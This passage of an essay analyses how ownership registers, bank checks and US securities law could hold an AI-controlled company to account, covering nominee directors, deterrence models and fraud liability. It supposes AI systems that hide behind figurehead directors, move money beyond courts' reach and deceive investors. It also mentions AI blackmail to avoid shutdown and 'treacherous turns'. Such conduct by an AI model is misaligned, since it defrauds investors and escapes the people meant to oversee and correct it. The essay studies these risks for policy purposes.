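FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says FinCEN will delete the information it had collected about US persons, and describes the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reporting duty and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says the states accuse FinCEN of rewriting the statute to exempt nearly every company that Congress meant to cover. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

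For now, an AI-controlled Delaware company does not have to tell the federal government who owns it. Neither does a Cayman company that sells shares to Americans but has not registered to do business in any state.

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Since 18 November 2025, nobody can form a UK company until its directors have verified their identity through a government website or an authorised agent. People with significant control must verify theirs within 14 days of the company's formation. The 12-month transition for existing directors and controllers has now ended. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of live companies have complied and that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million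 appointments* (Salvador, 2026) puts compliance at 88.1 percent on 11 November.

The penalties so far have been small. In September 2026 a London court convicted three directors in the first identity-verification prosecutions brought by the Insolvency Service, a government agency. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports fines of £80 to £307, plus costs. The largest fine went to a director who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague remain a director. Companies House has also postponed two related measures until at least November 2026, according to Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*. One would require anyone who files a document to verify their identity, and the other would require agents who file for companies to register as authorised providers.

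The main dispute in the EU has been over who may see the registers. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened them to the public, because it interfered too seriously with owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Several countries then closed their registers to the public. Under the replacement rules, authorities and banks have access, and others must show a legitimate interest, as a journalist investigating money laundering could. Someone about to invest in a company may also qualify but has to apply first. The regulation with the new ownership definitions applies from 10 July 2027, according to KG Legal, a Polish law firm.

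| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a domestic company report its owners to a central register? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can see the entry? | There is none | Anyone | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest |
| What if no human qualifies? | No report is necessary | The company states that it has no controller | From July 2027, the company must explain why and name its senior managers |

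Even the British system mainly confirms that the named people exist, much like the notary check at EDGAR.

### The shell company experiment

In many places, the best chance to find out who is behind a company is when an agent forms it. These agents, called corporate service providers or formation agents, file the paperwork and often supply an address. FATF standards require them to identify their customers, but many countries, including the United States, do not license them.

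Findley, Nielson and Sharman, three political scientists, tested whether these agents follow the standards. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email requested a company, mentioned confidentiality and tax, and asked what identity documents the provider needed. The researchers randomly varied who the customer was and what else the email said:

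- The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.
- The corruption-risk customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement.
- The terrorism-risk customer came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia.
- Other emails mentioned the FATF's identification rule or possible penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

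Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, a difference in the replies would show how providers reacted to the customer or the message.

In 48 percent of their replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Findley and colleagues also calculated that a customer would have to approach an average of 25.2 providers in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and only 7.8 in rich countries to get one offer of a company without showing any identification. In the Cayman Islands and Jersey, no provider made such an offer.

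US providers were among the worst at identifying their customers. About 77 percent of the emails in the separate US sample got no reply. Of the providers that did reply, 41.5 percent required no documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Only ten of the 1,722 US providers asked for certified identification.

Obvious warning signs made little difference. A corruption-risk customer outside the United States needed 11.3 approaches, almost the same as the 11.5 for the baseline customer. Terrorism risk raised the number to 18.5, mostly because fewer providers replied. Mentioning the FATF rule had no clear effect, but mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, made US providers less likely to offer anonymous companies.

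Most of the non-responses had little to do with caution about a dubious customer. When the researchers sent the silent providers a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent did not answer that either.

The experiment measured offers, and the researchers never bought a company, so some providers might have asked for a passport before taking payment. The results are still strong evidence that the written rules were a poor guide to what agents did. They also suggest that setting up a company offshore may be harder for a hidden controller than its reputation implies, because a Cayman agent is more likely to ask for documents than a US one.

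Although the experiment is old, it is still relevant to AI because writing to 25 providers takes a human a few hours but an AI system almost no effort. A check that works 24 times out of 25 is therefore much weaker against an automated customer that can keep trying, unless providers share information about the customers they turn away.

### Did agents improve?

Findley, Nielson and Sharman repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, with more than 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports no improvement. Offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, requests for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, and refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The two groups of providers were not the same, and the researchers think the differences may be too small to mean much. Even an unchanged result is disappointing,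 because many countries had tightened their ownership rules in the meantime.

A later test suggests that agents can become more careful. The team sent about 5,000 emails to law firms and company agents, half of them in the names of Russians under sanctions. According to UT Austin's *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion*, sanctions dating from 2012 seem to have become effective only after the 2022 invasion, when international scrutiny rose sharply. Agents could presumably learn to look for AI-controlled companies too, but they might not do so until after a scandal. Checking a name against a sanctions list is also much easier than finding out whether a director takes instructions from software.

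Some British company agents knew little about their customers. Tax Policy Associates' *Who's behind the fake banks on Companies House?* (2025) describes a man who repeatedly used a legitimate agent to form companies named after real banks. The agent told Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, that customers applied directly through its software and that it could not see or block an application before Companies House had processed it. The man would now have to find a director willing to pass an identity check, which is a real improvement.

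Closing down bad agents is possible but slow. Comsure's *UK Shuts Down TCSPs Company Formation Network Linked to 11,000 Overseas Businesses* (2026) reports that in 2026 the High Court shut three linked firms that had registered more than 11,000 UK companies, mostly for clients in China. In another case, a man whose name was not on the register appeared to control two UK firms serving China-based clients. He denied knowing of them, but Credit Connect's *Insolvency Service shuts two more businesses exploiting UK business register* reports that he held the lease on their premises and had signed a rental agreement with one of them. An AI needs no office, so the closest equivalent would be the account used to pay for its computing power, and investigators would have to get the account details from a cloud company.

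### What a nominee director may lawfully do

Many agents also supply nominee directors, which is legal in most countries. A foreign owner may need a resident director, as in Singapore, or may want to keep their name off a public register. Investment funds also appoint directors to represent them on the boards of companies they have backed.

A nominee director has the same legal duties as any other. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may take advice from anyone, presumably including an AI, but they must decide for themselves whether following it is good for the company. A director who has agreed in advance to follow all of an AI's instructions is therefore probably breaking the law from the first day, even if every instruction is sensible.

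But directors owe these duties to the company, and a company controlled by the AI is unlikely to sue its own director. Shareholders can sometimes sue on the company's behalf with a court's permission, and a liquidator can do so if the company fails.

UK law also recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. Courts can hold a shadow director liable for some of the same failures as a formally appointed director. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be a shadow director even if the directors usually follow its instructions. The concept can only help against a human or company that instructs the director through the AI.

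Some nominees have plainly exercised no judgement. In 2012 the Guardian reported that one British woman living on the Caribbean island of Nevis was a director of more than 1,200 companies. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year could give each company about 100 minutes a year. An AI that controlled many companies could use a nominee in the same way and would need only the nominee's signatures.

In Britain, each person who verifies their identity gets a personal code that links their appointments, so an investor or a bank could find out with a search if one figurehead fronted 300 companies. The search would find nothing unusual if each company had a different figurehead, but the AI would then have to recruit and pay 300 people, any of whom might reveal the arrangement.

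According to Tax Policy Associates, a foreign director whose UK company commits fraud will in practice face no consequences. Australia, Canada and Singapore address this by requiring a local director, and several offshore centres require a local agent instead. An ordinary UK company needs neither, so its director may be a figurehead whose identity has been verified but whom British courts cannot easily reach.

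### The bank account as a second check

Most companies that raise money need a bank account. Under FinCEN's customer due diligence rule, a US bank opening an account for a company generally has to collect the names of every human who owns 25 percent or more of it and of one human with significant responsibility for managing it, such as the chief executive. The August 2026 rule did not remove this duty, so banks are the main place where US companies still have to name a human. But Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN is legally required to revise the duty, and it is unclear how much of it will survive.

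The bank must verify that the named people are who they claim to be. It may usually take the customer's word that these people own or manage the company, unless it has reason to doubt this. A figurehead director who holds the office of chief executive can therefore complete the form truthfully.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) also tested banks, by forming 12 real shell companies in places with different risks and asking about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts. *Banking bad?* reports that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The amount of money the customer offered to bring made just as little difference. The researchers suggest that banks may follow fixed routines instead of weighing each case.

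ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies requesting documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. Papers for any representative, including a figurehead, might therefore have been enough. But the experiment covered only the first exchange of emails, and a bank might well demand more before opening an account.

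Banks also monitor accounts after opening them, which may be the better protection. Suppose the company raises its $4 million to develop software and then sends most of it to a crypto exchange within a week. Its bank would have good reason to call the director, and might freeze the account if the director could not explain the payment. This works only if the bank notices in time and the director cannot just repeat an answer that the AI has prepared.

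### How far the rules reach a figurehead

These checks work roughly as intended when a company has accountable founders, because the people named on the forms are the people in charge. When the named person is a figurehead, the checks still produce a real name and usually a genuine passport. Cheated investors can start their inquiries with that name, and the risk of exposure probably discourages some people from becoming figureheads. But none of the checks is designed to find out whether the human who holds an office makes the decisions that go with it. Someone would have to interview the director to find out, and the rules rarely require that for an ordinary company.

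Legislators could narrow the gap without treating AI systems as persons. A registry could require a company to declare whether an automated system directs its management and to name whoever deployed or pays for that system. If the company lied, the director who signed the declaration would have made a specific false statement, which is easier to prove than a failure to exercise independent judgement.

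If no person owns or runs the company, the requirements differ sharply between countries. The UK will not register a company without a verified human director. In the United States, if state law allows an LLC with no members, that LLC would not have to file an ownership report with FinCEN, but it could not name a manager on the form a bank requires to open an account. An AI seller without a company would have no legal person to hold the account. If either took cryptocurrency instead, it would face similar identity checks only when it tried to exchange the proceeds through a regulated business.

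## Does securities regulation still work when nobody can be punished?

Registers and identity checks give investors someone to pursue, but they deter fraud only if that person has something to lose. Most economic analysis of deterrence starts from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), in which a potential offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected sanction. The law deters the offence when p × S is greater than G, where p is the probability of receiving the sanction, S is the offender's loss from it and G is the gain.

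### A human promoter and an AI

Suppose someone could take $4 million from investors by selling shares in a company whose product does not exist. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are ordinarily detected. At that detection rate, a sanction has to cost the offender more than $12 million to deter the fraud.

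One possible offender is a human promoter who has $2 million besides the proceeds and would find four years in prison as bad as losing $6 million. Another is an AI that controls a company with $300,000 in its bank account and has moved everything else, including the rest of the proceeds, beyond the reach of any court.

| Cost if the fraud comes to light | Human promoter | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money returned to investors | $4 million | $300,000 |
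| Penalty | $2 million | Nothing left to take |
| Lost future earnings | $1.5 million | None |
| Prison | $6 million | None |
| Total | $13.5 million | $300,000 |
| Expected sanction (one third of the total) | $4.5 million | $100,000 |

The law deters the human only because of the threat of prison. Without prison, the expected sanction would be $2.5 million, and the fraud would be profitable. Neither perfect detection nor a larger fine would deter the AI, because it would still lose only $300,000 and keep $3.7 million.

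The detection rate is uncertain. Dyck and colleagues derived it from the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, which forced its former clients to take on new auditors and exposed them to much closer scrutiny. Frauds that had begun before the collapse surfaced about three times as often at those companies as at others. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 24 to 45 percent, and at 24 percent the human promoter would commit the fraud too. The data also cover only large public companies. Fewer analysts and journalists watch small private startups, so their detection rate could well be lower.

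The example assumes that the AI can lose only money. The threat of being shut down or retrained could also deter it, since either might frustrate its plans. But someone would have to find every copy, and securities law has no established sanction of this kind, although a court could perhaps order a developer to act.

### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant who cannot pay a court's judgment in full is "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this affects behaviour before anyone sues. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Such people take part in too many risky activities and take too little care when they do.

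In Shavell's model, spending x on care reduces the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes a loss L. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral person who is liable for every accident but has assets y of less than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. The less they own, the less care they take, and below some level of wealth they take none.

The problem is smaller if taking proper care removes all liability. For example, suppose a figurehead director with $100,000 signs a prospectus that could cause $2.4 million of losses. Checking it properly would cost $5,000 and reduce the chance of a serious falsehood from 10 to 6 percent.

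- For investors, the check is worth 4 percent of $2.4 million, or $96,000.
- If the director were liable for every falsehood, the check would save the director 4 percent of $100,000, or $4,000. The director would skip it.
- If the check gave the director a complete defence, it would save 10 percent of $100,000, or $10,000. The director would do it.

Section 11's due diligence defence gives even a fairly poor figurehead director some reason to investigate. But if the director had only $40,000 to lose, they wouldn't investigate under either rule.

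Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from defendants who cannot be found. In the figurehead case, the problem is mostly that the director cannot pay, since investors have the director's name. In the no-person case, investors may have nobody to find. Better identity checks make defendants easier to find, but they don't help investors collect from those who cannot pay.

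Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory liability insurance and a minimum level of assets. An insurer would have reason to examine an AI-controlled company before covering it. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when the insurer cannot observe how the customer behaves. An insurer might find it very hard to judge how careful an AI is. Insurers also commonly refuse to pay for deliberate fraud. A minimum-asset rule would work better against fraud, but a startup that already had millions of dollars would have less need to raise money.

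### Making gatekeepers pay

Another of Shavell's remedies extends liability to people who can control the wrongdoer and have assets of their own. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold third parties liable for misconduct they could have prevented but neither planned nor profited from. Kraakman argues that it should when four conditions hold: ordinary penalties fail to deter serious misconduct, third parties lack enough private reason to stop it, they can stop it reliably whatever the wrongdoer prefers, and the law can induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

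An AI with nothing to lose clearly meets the condition about penalties. A gatekeeper, by contrast, has a business to protect. Suppose an auditor would make $50,000 from an engagement and could owe investors $2.4 million if the accounts were false. The auditor should refuse the work if the chance of such a claim is above about 2 percent. An honest AI-controlled company might therefore struggle to find an auditor, which is a drawback of this approach.

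Gatekeeper liability can also compensate investors when the issuer has no money. *What Works in Securities Laws?* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2006) describes bonds that the Dutch bank ABN Amro underwrote in the late 1980s for a subsidiary of Co-op AG, a German group. The prospectus left out 214 affiliated companies with debts of 1.5 billion Deutschmarks. The issuer went bankrupt, and the Dutch courts held the bank liable because it should have investigated independently.

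The main weakness of relying on gatekeepers is that they can stop only the sales that need them. Neither Rule 506 nor Regulation S requires an auditor or underwriter, and a seller that takes cryptocurrency may not need a bank until later. Gatekeepers also depend on their clients' fees, and when several work on one offering, each may assume another has checked the difficult part.

### Which sanctions need a human?

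US securities law has many kinds of sanctions, and an AI-controlled company is exposed to several of them as long as it has money.

| Sanction | What it does | Does it need a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescission | The buyer returns the securities and recovers the price | No, but the seller must still have the money |
| Disgorgement and civil penalties | The defendant gives up its profits and pays a fine | No, but the defendant needs assets within reach |
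| Asset freeze | A bank or other custodian stops payments | No, but someone who will obey the court must hold the assets |
| Injunction | A court orders the defendant to stop | Not formally, though the threat of jail for disobedience does |
| Officer and director bar | Someone may no longer help run a public company | Yes |
| Prison | A court confines the offender | Yes |

An officer bar would remove the figurehead but leave the AI in control. An asset freeze is probably the most useful of these sanctions against an AI, because it can secure the money before it disappears and does not depend on deterrence. Telegram's investors recovered most of their money largely because the SEC acted early.

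### What happens to managers who get caught

*The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracks all 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of enforcement, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and most of them had been explicitly fired. They also lost money through fines, falling share values and restrictions on future work. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, with jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

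These consequences are serious, but fraud may still pay. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2020) compares what top managers gained from misconduct with what they lost when it was discovered. Overall, 32.9 percent of the managers came out ahead. The share was 8.1 percent in cases brought by the SEC and 43.5 percent where the company had only corrected its accounts. If 31 percent of misconduct comes to light, more than half of the managers in the sample would have gained by attempting it.

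The two studies are compatible, because Karpoff and colleagues measured punishment in cases the authorities pursued, while Amiram and colleagues also counted the benefits and included cases without an SEC action. Both suggest that official enforcement hurts the people it reaches. Most of that harm is losing a career or going to prison, which an AI cannot experience.

### Private lawsuits or public regulators?

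If punishing an AI is difficult, it matters which part of securities law protects investors. La Porta and colleagues asked lawyers in 49 countries about the rules that applied to a new share offering in December 2000, and compared the answers with the development of each country's stock market. Markets were more developed where the rules required disclosure and made it easier for investors to sue. The researchers found little evidence that public enforcement helped.

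In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, Jackson and Roe (2009) objected that this research had measured regulators' formal powers, which may differ greatly from what regulators do. They measured regulators' budgets and staff numbers instead. By this measure, public enforcement mattered about as much as disclosure, and more than the rules on private lawsuits.

Budgets and staff seem a better measure, since a regulator with broad powers but only ten employees will deter few people. But Jackson and Roe acknowledge that cause and effect probably run both ways, because a country with many shareholders may vote for a larger regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024), which Jackson wrote with Jeffery Zhang, says later research has established that enforcement affects markets. Jackson and Zhang find the evidence on crypto much harder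 to interpret, because prices are volatile and enforcement could lower a price simply by exposing a bad investment.

None of this research examined issuers without accountable humans, and private and public enforcement would both be weaker against them. A private lawsuit needs a defendant who can pay. Jackson and Roe point out that only public authorities can revoke licences or impose criminal penalties, but an AI-controlled issuer may have no licence and cannot go to prison.

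Disclosure would suffer too. La Porta and colleagues discuss a theory in which honest sellers reveal everything because investors assume the worst about anything left out. The theory holds only if lying brings an automatic sanction. Without one, a dishonest AI can make the same claims as an honest one, so careful investors would have to offer both a lower price.

### The SEC's caseload

Recent enforcement totals suggest that p, the probability of a sanction, may be falling. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives totals of 583 for fiscal 2024 and 456 for fiscal 2025, so the number fell by 40 percent in two years. According to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, the 2025 total was already the lowest in at least 20 years.

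The dollar amounts are a poorer guide because one case distorts them. Courts and the SEC ordered $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025 and $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, but Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) attributes $14.9 billion of the 2025 total to the Stanford Ponzi scheme. Harmed investors received more in 2026, about $731 million compared with $262 million in 2025.

The SEC says that case counts are not the best measure of its work and that it now concentrates on serious fraud. Offering fraud was among its largest categories of cases in 2026, so a fraudulent startup could still face enforcement. WilmerHale expects the agency's new AI office to spot anomalies earlier. But the SEC still relies heavily on acting against individuals. It charged at least one individual in two thirds of its standalone cases, and in another 113 proceedings it sought to bar or suspend individuals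 from parts of the industry.

### Is it fraud to hide the AI?

The SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, applies to both registered and exempt sales, though *Morrison* limits its reach abroad. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make other statements misleading.

Silence alone does not breach Rule 10b-5(b), but a half-truth can. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court compared a child who does not mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert, which is a half-truth. An AI-controlled company that sold shares to accredited investors under Rule 506(b) and said nothing about its management might therefore escape this part of the rule. But few investors would buy without asking who runs the company, and "our chief executive leads product strategy" would be at best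 a half-truth if the chief executive only passes on an AI's decisions.

The hidden fact must also be material. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), this means a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information. AI control would very likely qualify, because it affects whether the business could survive losing access to the model, who could correct a bad decision, and whom investors could sue. Investors are entitled to decide for themselves whether AI control matters, even though a company could argue that its AI manages as well as a human and only results count.

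Two cases from 2025 concern the opposite deception, in which humans did work that investors thought software was doing. In January the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed human help. In April the SEC and the Justice Department charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that contract workers completed the purchases by hand.

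A settlement and a set of charges do not bind later courts, but the authorities evidently think investors care whether a human or a machine does the work. If this matters for taking hamburger orders, it should matter at least as much for running the company.

### Whose intent counts?

Rule 10b-5 requires intent to deceive, or at least recklessness, and a private plaintiff must point to facts that strongly suggest one or the other. This makes suing much harder than under section 11, where intent is irrelevant. For example, an AI might tell an investor that a company has 40 customers when it has four, without the director ever seeing the message.

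A court could look for intent in three places:

- **The director.** If the director knew that the AI invented figures and let it continue, this was probably reckless. A director who had no warning may have been only careless.
- **The deployer.** Someone who told the AI to raise money "by any means" might be reckless too, but one who told it to be truthful has a good defence.
- **The company.** Its employees' knowledge normally counts as its own, but courts disagree about whether the person who made the statement must be the one who knew it was false.

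Some courts will infer a company's intent without identifying a guilty employee. In the *Tellabs* litigation, a federal appeals court imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. The court reasoned that officials who knew the truth must have approved such an announcement. That inference fails for an AI-controlled company, because perhaps no human approved the announcement.

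Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should not let people escape liability by using software that has no intentions. They would hold AI systems, and the people and companies that use them, to objective standards of conduct. A court might ask whether a reasonable company would have checked the AI's figures before letting it answer investors. This approach would close much of the gap in liability, but it is a negligence standard, and the Supreme Court has held that negligence is not enough under Rule 10b-5.

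Other laws already require only negligence. The SEC can sue for negligence under parts of section 17(a) of the 1933 Act, and many state laws let buyers undo a sale unless the seller proves it took reasonable care. An AI's lack of intent would not protect the company from every claim, but it would make private lawsuits under the main federal rule harder to win.

### Who "made" the statement?

Rule 10b-5's ban on false statements applies to the person who "makes" one. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), an investment adviser had allegedly helped write false prospectuses for the funds it advised. The Supreme Court held that the maker is whoever has "ultimate authority over the statement", and compared the adviser to a speechwriter. The funds had made the statements, so the adviser was not liable for making them.

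An AI that drafts a prospectus resembles the speechwriter, and the company that issues the document is its maker. This seems right even if no human reads the text before it is issued. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, and made the airline compensate a customer. A US court would probably treat a company's AI the same way.

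*Janus* offers a better defense to someone hiding behind a figurehead. If the director has formal authority over the prospectus, a deployer who supplied the false figures through an AI might not count as having made the statement. But in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a banker who knowingly emailed his boss's false statements to investors had taken part in a fraudulent scheme, even if he had not made them. A deployer who knowingly used an AI to spread lies could be liable for the same reason, but not one who knew nothing about them.

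In the no-person case, the AI would have ultimate authority over what it told investors. Since the AI is not a legal person, its statements might have no "maker" under Rule 10b-5.

### Holding the humans liable

The most conventional remedy is to hold the deployer or the figurehead liable for whatever the AI does. Arbel and colleagues quote Balkin's view that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Legislators could take this approach without deciding anything about an AI's mind or legal status, for example by making deployers liable for their AI systems' false statements regardless of what the deployers knew.

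Arbel and colleagues object that capable agents will sometimes pursue their goals through harmful conduct without asking or telling any human. Deployer liability cannot then work in the usual way, because the deployer never has the chance to refuse. A poor deployer would also still be judgment-proof, and if the AI acts on its own, there is no defendant.

Employers already pay for many wrongs they did not order, which encourages them to choose and supervise their staff carefully. Liability could likewise encourage deployers to be careful about whether they let an AI contact investors or move money. This argument holds where a solvent human made that decision, but not where the AI escaped its deployer's control or nobody can identify the deployer.

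### AI systems that obey the law

Another approach is to prevent the offence without relying on punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should design AI agents for high-stakes work to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal instructions, even from the people they serve. Such an agent would refuse to send investors a false sales figure even if nobody could punish it.

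This would solve the judgment-proof problem directly, since the agent's conduct would not depend on its assets. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, and note that the problem of giving AI systems reliable goals may never be solved. Fraudsters could also choose a model without such training, and an AI that ignored its developer's wishes would probably ignore securities law too.

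A partial safeguard may still be worthwhile, because most people who use AI to raise money will use ordinary commercial systems. Gatekeepers could strengthen it by dealing only with agents that had passed an independent test. But the law would have to be clear enough for an agent to follow. A rule against inventing customers is easy to apply, but experienced judges disagree about when a token is a security. In such cases, an agent could ask a lawyer before selling anything.

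### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2024) argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems with rights to own property, make contracts and sue would have more reason to cooperate with humans. Their later work with Arbel on the A-corp applies this idea to liability. If a sanction sets back an AI's goals by more than the offence advances them, a competent AI should avoid the offence. The argument does not require the AI to be conscious or to care about the law.

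The AI would need a large stake to lose. To deter a $4 million fraud that has a one-in-three chance of being detected, the potential loss must exceed $12 million. Even if a court could recover the whole $4 million, the A-corp would need over $8 million in other assets that the court could seize. A company with that much probably wouldn't need investors' money. An AI might also behave well for years and then commit one fraud large enough to justify losing everything, which Arbel and colleagues discuss under the heading "treacherous turns".

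One reply is that a company has future profits to lose as well as current assets. An AI-run business that expected to earn $15 million over the next decade would have a strong reason to stay honest, if its AI cared about those profits and could not easily earn them through another company.

Investors who pay in stages reduce the gain from fraud rather than increase the penalty for it. They can see whether the company has delivered a working product, so this protection does not depend on the SEC detecting a fraud. It weakens with each payment because the AI has less money left to wait for, and after the last payment it has none.
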